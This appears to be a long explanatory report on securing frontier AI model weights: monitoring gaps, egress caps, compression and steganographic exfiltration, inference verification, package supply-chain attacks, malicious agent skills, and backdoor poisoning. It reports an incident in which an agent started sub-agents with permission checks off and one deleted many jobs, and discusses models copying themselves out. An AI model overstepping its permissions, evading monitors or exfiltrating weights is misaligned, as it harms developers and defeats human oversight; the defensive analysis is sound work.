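By August, monitoring coverage had become more uneven, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. One monitor covered all the extended reasoning that models produced in common agent tools, but not the prompts. Another had access to the prompts and checked 25 percent of consequential actions in the usual coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of other internal tool-use traffic. If the sampling is random, the second monitor has about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one of 100 harmful steps in that other traffic, compared with a 94 percent chance of checking at least one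 of ten in the coding tools.

The same edition describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked agents from running without permission checks, but Anthropic's monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

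In that case, ordinary access rules failed once an agent inherited an employee's permissions and passed them on to other agents that nobody had approved. Nothing described there suggests that weights were stolen. Under the least-privilege rule, the agent would have its own account, with less access than the employee has.

Agents could also steal weights on their own initiative. Anthropic's February list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe includes copying itself out and running on its own. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping in this way and wants better arguments. This doubt is reasonable because the models help write the company's code and operate its machines.

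### What developers say and what others have checked

Anthropic has described its controls in more detail with each publication. In an early statement, *Frontier Model Security*, the company said it was putting two-party controls in place. In May 2025 it introduced protections under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its own label for stronger safeguards on models that could help people do serious harm. It listed two-party authorisation, control over the software on employees' devices, rules for changing code and limits on outgoing data. The ten controls of February 2026 are also part of ASL-3.

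The August edition lists the same ten controls, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, but Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of them and did not identify which six. In February it had marked a single redaction in the list, in the entry on second approvals. The controls may have more exceptions than before, or Anthropic may have become more open about having exceptions. Anthropic has good reason not to reveal gaps to attackers, but outsiders can't judge how much protection a control gives without knowing when it applies.

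Both editions also set out whom the controls are for. Anthropic aims to protect its ASL-3 weights against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. In February it placed these out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or by recruiting insiders
- roughly ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can build new attacks on zero-days
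- "sophisticated insiders", and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights

The exclusions in August appear to have been much the same, as the commentary mentions sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. It expects the task to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because attackers gain from better AI faster than defenders do. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive by comparison as it makes distillation, or copying Claude's abilities through its answers, harder.

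Other developers' published commitments are mostly less specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 companies' policies, which is almost every developer with a policy. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities trigger extra safeguards. Promises to protect weights can be very general, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticises frontier companies for not specifying their security measures for higher-risk models.

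That analysis also found a gap in OpenAI's policy for models used only inside the company. OpenAI committed to additional safeguards for such a model only once it had reached, or was about to reach, "Critical" capability, the top rating in OpenAI's framework. An internal model could therefore be more dangerous than any model OpenAI sells and still not trigger those safeguards. A thief would have at least as much reason to steal an unreleased model as a released one, so it makes little sense to set a higher threshold for protecting it.

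All of this comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, under which an auditor examines whether controls worked over several months, and with two international standards for managing information security and AI. That is a modest claim, and these frameworks test whether a company has sound controls and follows them, not whether a crime syndicate could get past them.

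Outsiders have checked some of the developers' security measures. An employee of METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, can order an external review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August edition, Mowshowitz notes. Security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). This fits Anthropic's admission that it can't yet stop the most capable states.

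### Who is a "sophisticated insider"?

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time, regardless of skill or motive. The researcher with the compression project became one as soon as her job allowed her to ask for the weights, so Anthropic does not promise that ASL-3 would stop her from stealing them. The controls may still stop her, since second approvals and data limits apply to her too.

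Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. SL3 covers an employee with access, but ASL-3 excludes the employees whose access matters most, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3's requirements on insiders.

The public dispute is mainly about people outside Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of May 2025 promised strong protection against, among others, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees", with an exception for sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company was probably breaking that promise. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' machines, and the weights have to be decrypted there, so they can be no safer than the host's own security. Some of the hosts compete with Anthropic in AI, and each could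 in principle assemble an espionage team with its management's support. The paper considers Anthropic unlikely to withstand such a team and finds no exception for the hosts in the policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, commented on the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. In the discussion that followed, the post drew the objection that the May 2025 revision of the policy had put this scenario out of scope. Anthropic's critic replied that this would make the chief executives of Microsoft and Google DeepMind insiders with authorised access to Claude's weights, which few readers of the policy would guess.

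A respondent from Anthropic's side rejected that reading, saying the policy does cover attackers at a partner company who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. Their impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such attackers, though they did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. They added that a theft by an out-of-scope attacker would still be unacceptable, and that Anthropic would treat it as a security incident.

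The critic's reading of the wording is more convincing. "Internal employees" most naturally means Anthropic's own staff, and a reader who sees corporate espionage on the list of covered threats would expect it to include espionage by a rival that owns the servers. It is much less clear whether Anthropic broke its commitment. That depends on how many people at the hosts have authorised access, which the critic first put in the hundreds and then conceded might be only tens, and on whether the technical barriers would stop everyone else.

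Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Version 3 dropped the fixed lists of required controls, which the company had found too rigid. But the February report, issued under the new policy, still includes corporate spies among the attackers the controls should stop and defines sophisticated insiders by their access, so the disagreement about the hosts is unresolved.

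## Could an intruder copy a model out unnoticed?

An intruder who takes over a server that runs a frontier model for customers can read the decrypted weights in its memory, but still has to copy them out. Security specialists call this exfiltration, and the size of the files makes it slow. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, as much as about 670 million 500-word answers at roughly three kilobytes each.

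Emails and source code are small enough to leave almost any network quickly. Weights are so large that a developer might protect them by capping how much data its servers can send, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Such a cap is called an egress limit. The time a thief needs under one is

time = file size / (compression factor × permitted rate)

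where the compression factor is the number of times smaller the thief has made the file. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes take two million seconds, or about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, they need about a day and a half. Both figures assume that the thief uses the entire allowance and leaves nothing for customers, so a real theft under the same cap would take longer.

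### How low the cap can go

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 600 gigabytes of plain text, so OpenAI took under four days to send out as much data as a two-terabyte model contains. A cap that allowed this traffic would have given little protection if a thief could use much of the allowance.

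Greenblatt thought the text produced by a developer's best model could still take up much less space than its weights. A company that spent far more on running a model than on training it would usually benefit from training a better one, so the amount of text a top model produces should stay roughly proportional to its size. He imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for every person on Earth. If the developer could compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token, all eight billion books would come to about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. That rate was optimistic, because Fabien Roger's tests on small models got below one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

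Greenblatt put the chance at about 25 percent that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and at about 60 percent that they would be a useful line of defence even if they couldn't guarantee that. He later became somewhat less hopeful because OpenAI's newer models seemed to be getting smaller. The largest open models have since grown, and Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor. Models also now do much of their reasoning in text that customers never receive and that doesn't have to leave the data centre.

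Shrinking the answers further would allow a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small model as a codebook shared by sender and receiver, so that the sender needs to transmit only what the model would not have predicted. With versions of the small model tuned to particular topics, this compressed chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their original size without losing any text, compared with 18 percent for the untuned model.

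They also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model sends back only ten bits. They tested this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one, on problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve. With Opus's answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. But it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On school mathematics it solved 19 percent alone and 23 percent with Opus's help, and on simple programming tasks 36 percent alone and 38 percent with help. Most of the gain apparently came from making Haiku check its work, so a customer who paid for Opus would get something much closer to Haiku.

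Rinberg and colleagues suggest reserving the strictest limits for the most capable models. That seems more realistic for a model a company uses internally than for one it sells. They also warn that an intruder could use the same compression to steal more information under a given cap.

Anthropic has had egress limits since May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described them as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls, and did not give the cap. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the permitted rate so low that even a thief who had badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to work out how data left its network, which helped it detect intrusions. It said it might one day have to move the weights to a network with no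 outside connection.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a proposed standard for RAND's top security level, goes further. It calls for hardware to enforce the cap on data leaving the machines that can read the weights, so that the cap holds even if an intruder has beaten every other defence. Staff would carry anything larger out on encrypted physical media. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates over fast links throughout training. The draft suggests swapping updates once a day on physical media, but describes this idea as speculative.

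### How small a thief can make the file

The day-and-a-half figure depends on the thief compressing the weights sixteenfold. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but usually by a factor of four at most, because they need the compressed model to answer quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights further because they can spend days unpacking the file on their own machines and then repair the damage with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

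*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) measures how much difference this freedom makes. In the paper's scenario, an intruder already controls the server and can read the weights, but can't enter the building. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide the data inside ordinary-looking replies to customer accounts that the intruder controls. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

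Brown and colleagues' best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that normally uses 16 bits per parameter. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6 percent, no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge had survived in the compressed file. They call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

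The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, dropping from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter and losing five points even at 3 bits. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain much of the difference. The study's upper figure of a hundredfold or more comes from Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed close to the originals at a tenth of a bit per parameter, but Brown and colleagues did not fully test how well that compressed model still worked. Larger models may well be easier to compress, as they suggest, but hundredfold compression has not been established for a frontier model.

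Some frontier models also have less room left for compression. Kimi K3, for example, already uses little more than four bits per parameter. Copying out its 1.56 terabytes at one megabyte per second would take 18 days. If a thief could compress it to one bit per parameter, copying would take four days, which is between four and five times faster rather than sixteen.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a 3.6-terabyte model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They allowed the intruder up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users and let hidden data make up as much as a tenth of each reply. They also assumed 32-fold compression, which they describe as extreme. These assumptions give the following times.

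| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

The second row matches the study's main claim that compression cuts the time from months to days. With text alone, the thief would still need half a year. Adding a single image per user makes the theft about fifty times faster, a larger speedup than compression gives. So a developer may gain more from separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce images, sound and video. Brown and colleagues recommend this because the language model's servers would then need to send out little more than text.

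They also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would add at most a few hours to a theft that takes a day and a half.

Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that standard mathematics could undo much of the rearrangement. They repaired a single layer with little effort, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the method isn't enough by itself.

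They were most hopeful about a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was running. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens. However, they did not test it against someone trying to remove it, and the retraining in their own compression experiment was about 800 times longer than in this test. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it could help a developer prove that a rival's product is a stolen copy and find the server it came from. It is useless against an intelligence service that never lets anyone else examine the model.

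### Checking that the replies are genuine

If an intruder has to hide the weights in replies, the developer can look for replies the model would not have written. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes a simple filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filter would catch long strings of odd characters, but a careful intruder can hide data in sentences that read normally.

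A stricter check relies on a language model's replies being nearly reproducible. At each step, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is and picks one using a pseudo-random number. A starting value called the seed determines all of these numbers, so the same model, prompt and seed should always produce the same reply. In practice, replies can differ slightly because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their work. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. There was only one continuation at about 95 percent of the points in the resulting texts. For a small Llama model on a machine they controlled, the share was 99.8 percent.

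Under this proposal, the developer logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate server takes a random sample and works out which tokens the model could plausibly have chosen at each position. A position with only one plausible token can't carry hidden data, one with two can carry one bit, and one with four can carry two bits. Adding these up gives an upper limit on how much data an intruder could hide without failing the check, whatever encoding they use.

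Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the ceiling was below 0.5 percent of the information the replies could otherwise have carried, which would slow a thief by a factor of at least 200. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That assumes the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could compress them sixteenfold, the 200 days would fall to less than two weeks. But a thief would reach the ceiling only by using all the available capacity, and a real one would probably manage much less.

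The rate of false alarms is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues put it below 1 percent in their abstract and at 0.01 percent in their list of results. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At 0.01 percent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one false alarm, while at 1 percent almost all would. Either way, a security team would have to combine the results by account, machine or period before acting on them. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do this, because the best method depends on how the thief spreads the data.

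The check takes fairly little compute. The server can process the finished text in a single pass instead of writing the reply again, which is typically three to ten times as fast. It can also check only a small sample. If one message in a hundred carries hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. Finding a hundred, which would be much more convincing evidence, takes 12,460 checks.

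All of this depends on the logs being complete, the verification server being uncompromised, and the intruder being unable to predict the sample or choose the seeds. The ceiling also ignores signals sent by other means, such as tiny delays between replies. An intruder with enough access to read the weights may be close to getting around the check in one of these ways. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest isolating the verification server almost completely and letting it send out only its verdicts, which is feasible because it doesn't have to keep up with customer requests.

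The tests also did not include a frontier model or speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model by letting a smaller one draft its text. Some versions of this technique would leave more room for hidden data. The tests covered only text, and the compression study suggests that hidden data could get out much faster through images, voice and video.

### Exits the cap does not cover

An egress limit can't stop someone who walks out with the weights on a portable drive. Greenblatt acknowledged this but thought that forcing thieves to attempt physical theft would be a big win in itself.

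Developers also have to move weights in bulk themselves, because each new model has to reach every data centre that will run it, including those of outside cloud companies. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, each delivery of a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. Developers will probably exempt these deliveries from the cap, and an intruder who can pass off a theft as a routine delivery will then avoid it too. Delivering the weights on physical media would remove the need for an exemption, but it would slow releases.

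The cap also has to cover the total data leaving, since a thief can split the file. If a developer keeps the same weights at twenty sites and caps each site at one megabyte per second, an intruder who controls all of them needs about 28 hours instead of 23 days. Rinberg and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the model, perhaps before anyone can react. They also list exits unrelated to customers, such as the machines engineers use to build software and fine-tune models, and the accounts that store the results.

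A developer might keep encrypted copies of the weights on a backup service with looser limits, because nobody can read them without the key. But an intruder who copies a backup then only needs to take the key from the well-guarded data centre. The key is tiny, so the size of the weights no longer protects them. Every store that holds a copy, even an encrypted one, therefore needs its own limit.

A model's large size can make it hard to copy out unnoticed, but smaller secrets lack that protection. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. That is too little to hold a two-terabyte model, even at the 160-fold compression that Brown and colleagues suggest might be possible, but enough for a developer's source code and many research insights. An intruder might also leave the weights in place and run the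 model on the developer's own chips without the usual monitoring. Greenblatt thought this would probably be considerably less bad than theft but could still cause huge problems.

### How quickly someone has to notice

Delay helps only if the developer discovers the theft and stops it in time. If the chance of discovery is *p* each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a 23-day theft, a developer needs about a 12 percent chance of noticing it each day. Stealing the compressed version takes a day and a half, so the developer needs about an 87 percent chance of noticing it each day.

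Brown and colleagues assume only a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a four-month theft succeeds 89 percent of the time, and using compression to cut it to four days raises that to over 99 percent. If the chance were 5 percent a day, the four-month theft would almost always fail, but the four-day one would still succeed about 83 percent of the time. So compression helps a thief most against a developer whose monitoring is fairly good but slow.

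Google took nineteen months to discover Linwei Ding's first upload, but Ding sent documents. Someone moving terabytes through a capped connection would have to use much of its capacity for days or weeks, which should be far easier to spot. Assuming a constant daily chance of detection therefore probably understates the chance of catching a thief who moves quickly, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect. Their model also leaves out the need to compress the weights on the developer's own servers, which might set off an alarm before any data had left.

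A day and a half is still very short for a human investigation, since a thief who started on a Friday evening could finish on Sunday morning. The first response therefore has to be automatic. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes security systems that block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. But every false alarm cuts off paying customers, and after several, a company will be tempted to make the system less sensitive.

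Slowing the traffic is a gentler option. Rinberg and colleagues suggest first reducing how much a suspicious account or machine can send, then isolating machines that keep raising alarms and having people review the evidence. If an alarm automatically cut the permitted rate tenfold, the rest of a theft that would have taken a day and a half would take up to two weeks, and most customers on the affected machines would get slower service rather than none. Investigators would then have to find out how the intruder got in, because a thief who has half the file can come back for the rest.

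## How do outside software, data and model files bring an attack in?

An intruder who wants to copy a model's weights has to run code on a machine that can read them, and the developer may unknowingly install that code. AI companies write only part of the software they run. The rest comes from volunteers, other companies and public registries, and much of their training data comes from strangers on the web. A malicious file can do a different kind of damage at each stage, from bringing in this outside material to running the model for customers.

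| Stage | What the developer takes from others | What a malicious version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Web pages, licensed collections, experts' written answers | Teach the model hidden behaviour |
| Writing and building code | Software packages, code scanners, build tools | Steal engineers' passwords and keys |
| Training and experiments | Training libraries, other developers' models | Run commands on research machines |
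| Serving customers | Server software, programs that route requests | Read weights or customers' data |
| Working through AI agents | Add-ons and connections to other services | Misuse whatever the agent can reach |

### How trust passes along the chain

A dependency is an outside component that a program needs to run. Most AI research code is written in Python, whose users get their dependencies mainly from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish. When an engineer installs a package, the installer also fetches any missing dependencies, then the dependencies of those packages, and so on. Installing one package may therefore bring in dozens of others by people the engineer has never heard of.

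Each package runs with the privileges of the program that loads it. Python does not isolate a program from its dependencies, so a package for formatting dates can read every file that the program can read. Even if a company lets only certain programs open the weights, every package those programs load can open them too.

This trust also covers future versions. An engineer can "pin" a dependency by naming the exact version to install. If she doesn't, the installer normally takes the newest one, so whoever controls the package can put new code on her machine without asking her again.

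### Hijacked and imitated packages

Most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created packages, often under a name that resembles a popular one. An imitation can also reach people who type the correct name. In December 2022, the nightly version of PyTorch, a test release of the library that many AI laboratories use to train models, needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own registry. Somebody published a different package under the same name on PyPI, and the installer downloaded that one instead. For five days from 25 December, people who installed the nightly version on Linux got the impostor, which collected files and login keys and sent them away. It was downloaded about 2,300 times. The stable version of PyTorch, which most people used, was not affected.

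Hijacking a real package reaches more people because users already trust it. In December 2024, attackers took over the automated process that built releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images, and added a program that mined cryptocurrency. The first bad version stayed available for about twelve hours. The maintainers' replacement contained the same malware because the attackers still controlled the build process, and two days later more bad versions appeared. PyPI published an analysis of the attack the following week. Victims had a fair chance of noticing the miner because mining slows a computer down, but malware that copies a few keys and then stops is much harder to notice.

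LiteLLM, which attackers hijacked twice in 2026, matters more to AI companies. This open-source library lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one common format, so it often holds the keys to every AI service a company pays for. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the first attack to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security weaknesses. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build process, which apparently exposed the credentials for publishing new versions. On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

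The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that inspecting the project's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers had changed only the published package. A mistake by the malware's makers helped expose it. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, and would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise.

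PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the bad LiteLLM versions. PyPI received the first warning 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's timeline fits the download count better, because LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes, even counting people who asked for an older, safe version.

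PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installs were unpinned. A build machine that fetched the newest version every hour was certain to get a bad copy, while one that did so once a week at a random time had about a 1.5 percent chance. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would have avoided the problem, provided that somebody else discovered the bad release in the meantime. Some victims got LiteLLM only because they had installed an agent framework or another AI tool that depended on it.

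The number of organisations that lost something is hard to determine. In August the security firm CloudSEK linked more than 2,500 organisations to files that the attackers had captured, but The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that this figure measures potential exposure, not victims. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* gives a figure of 434,000 compromised build pipelines, which is suspiciously close to the number of captured files that The Hacker News reports. One pipeline can produce many files, so the true number of pipelines is probably much lower. An independent researcher who tested stolen keys reported that some still worked almost five months after the attack.

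### What the attack did to an AI supplier

Mercor, a startup that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed that it was among the companies affected. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor did not confirm that figure, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

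The AI companies worried about their research secrets as well as personal information. Material that a laboratory sends to its data suppliers can reveal which skills it wants its next model to learn and how it grades the answers, the kind of research insights that RAND found so hard to guard. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked. Anthropic also investigated, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

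The commercial damage to Mercor seems to have been limited. By July it was discussing an investment that would double its value to $20 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. None of these accounts reports a theft of model weights, but a laboratory that had never installed LiteLLM could still have lost secrets through a supplier that had installed it.

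### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers got through it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when somebody at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the exposed keys, but nobody cancelled the master key.

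On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system contained a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire code account, although the agents only needed to propose code changes. The attacker then used the owner's access to steal tokens from two engineers.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Two-person approval works only if different people control the two accounts, and here one intruder controlled both. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

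On 21 October LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was therefore genuine, and checking it would have shown a customer only that the file came from LiteLLM. PyPI's copy stayed available for an hour and 43 minutes. The ready-to-run copies on another registry stayed up almost an hour longer, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

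The package was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, cited in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Its malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. This matches a known crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

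The attackers apparently wanted to use the models for free and had little interest in copying them. But a state that wanted the weights could use the same route, and would have good reason to leave the victim's other credentials alone to avoid detection.

AI developers' own packages can carry malware too. In May 2026 an attack on more than 170 packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript, also reached two on PyPI, including Mistral's official package for using its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and had never installed the package. Leaving out a dependency is an unusually reliable defence, but developers must then write and maintain the replacement code themselves.

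### Add-ons that an agent obeys

AI agents have created a newer kind of dependency. Users can extend an agent with connectors, which let it operate services such as email, and with "skills", which are folders of written instructions and sometimes small programs. A malicious skill can use plain English instructions, without any harmful code, to get the agent to download a program or send a file somewhere, and the agent may do so with its user's permissions. A scanner built to recognise malicious code can easily miss such instructions.

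In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported a malicious connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next added a line of code that secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. In February 2026 the same firm examined 2,857 skills on the main marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and found that 341, or about 12 percent, were malicious. TechRadar later reported 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills. Automated systems can inflate download counts, so the number of people harmed may be far smaller.

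A company can forbid unapproved add-ons on machines that can access the weights. But the agent also reads web pages, documents and error messages, and an attacker can put instructions in any of them. Limiting what the agent can do is therefore more reliable than trying to vet everything it reads.

### Model files that run code

Researchers often download other developers' models to compare them with their own or to build on them. For years, many of these models came in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is closer to a small program than to a list of numbers. It holds step-by-step instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind of instruction makes the computer call a function named in the file. Model files normally use this to put the weights back into their proper structure, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs commands on the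 machine.

The commands run while the file is loading, before the model produces any output. The model may then work normally, so testing its answers won't reveal the attack. The commands can reach any valuable systems that the researcher's account can reach.

In early 2024 the software company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Some were probably security researchers' experiments, but at least one tried to give an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. A year later the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models there that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Newer versions of PyTorch refuse most function calls in model files by default, and formats that store only numbers prevent this kind of attack.

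A file that can't run code may still contain a doctored model, because the weights themselves can be altered. In 2023 the French startup Mithril Security changed the weights of an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered most other questions normally. To show how such a model might spread, the company uploaded it under the name of the original developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing.

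### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't change a model's weights directly may be able to influence them through the training data, without access to the developer's machines. Large image collections, for example, are often lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses expire, and anybody can then buy them and put up something else. Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two large image collections.

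The danger of such a small share depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

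They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then random words. The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, so that the model would write normally until it encountered the phrase and then produce gibberish.

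The attack worked reliably with 250 documents in models of all four sizes, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so if the attack had needed a fixed percentage of the training text, the largest model would have required over 5,000 documents instead of 250. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. An attacker could write that many in a few days, or have a language model write them in minutes.

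The result does not show that 250 web pages can corrupt Claude or ChatGPT. A backdoor that made a model write subtly unsafe code might need many more examples than one that made it write gibberish, which is easy to produce and to measure. Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and nobody has published a similar test at that size. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, then wait months to find out whether the attack worked.

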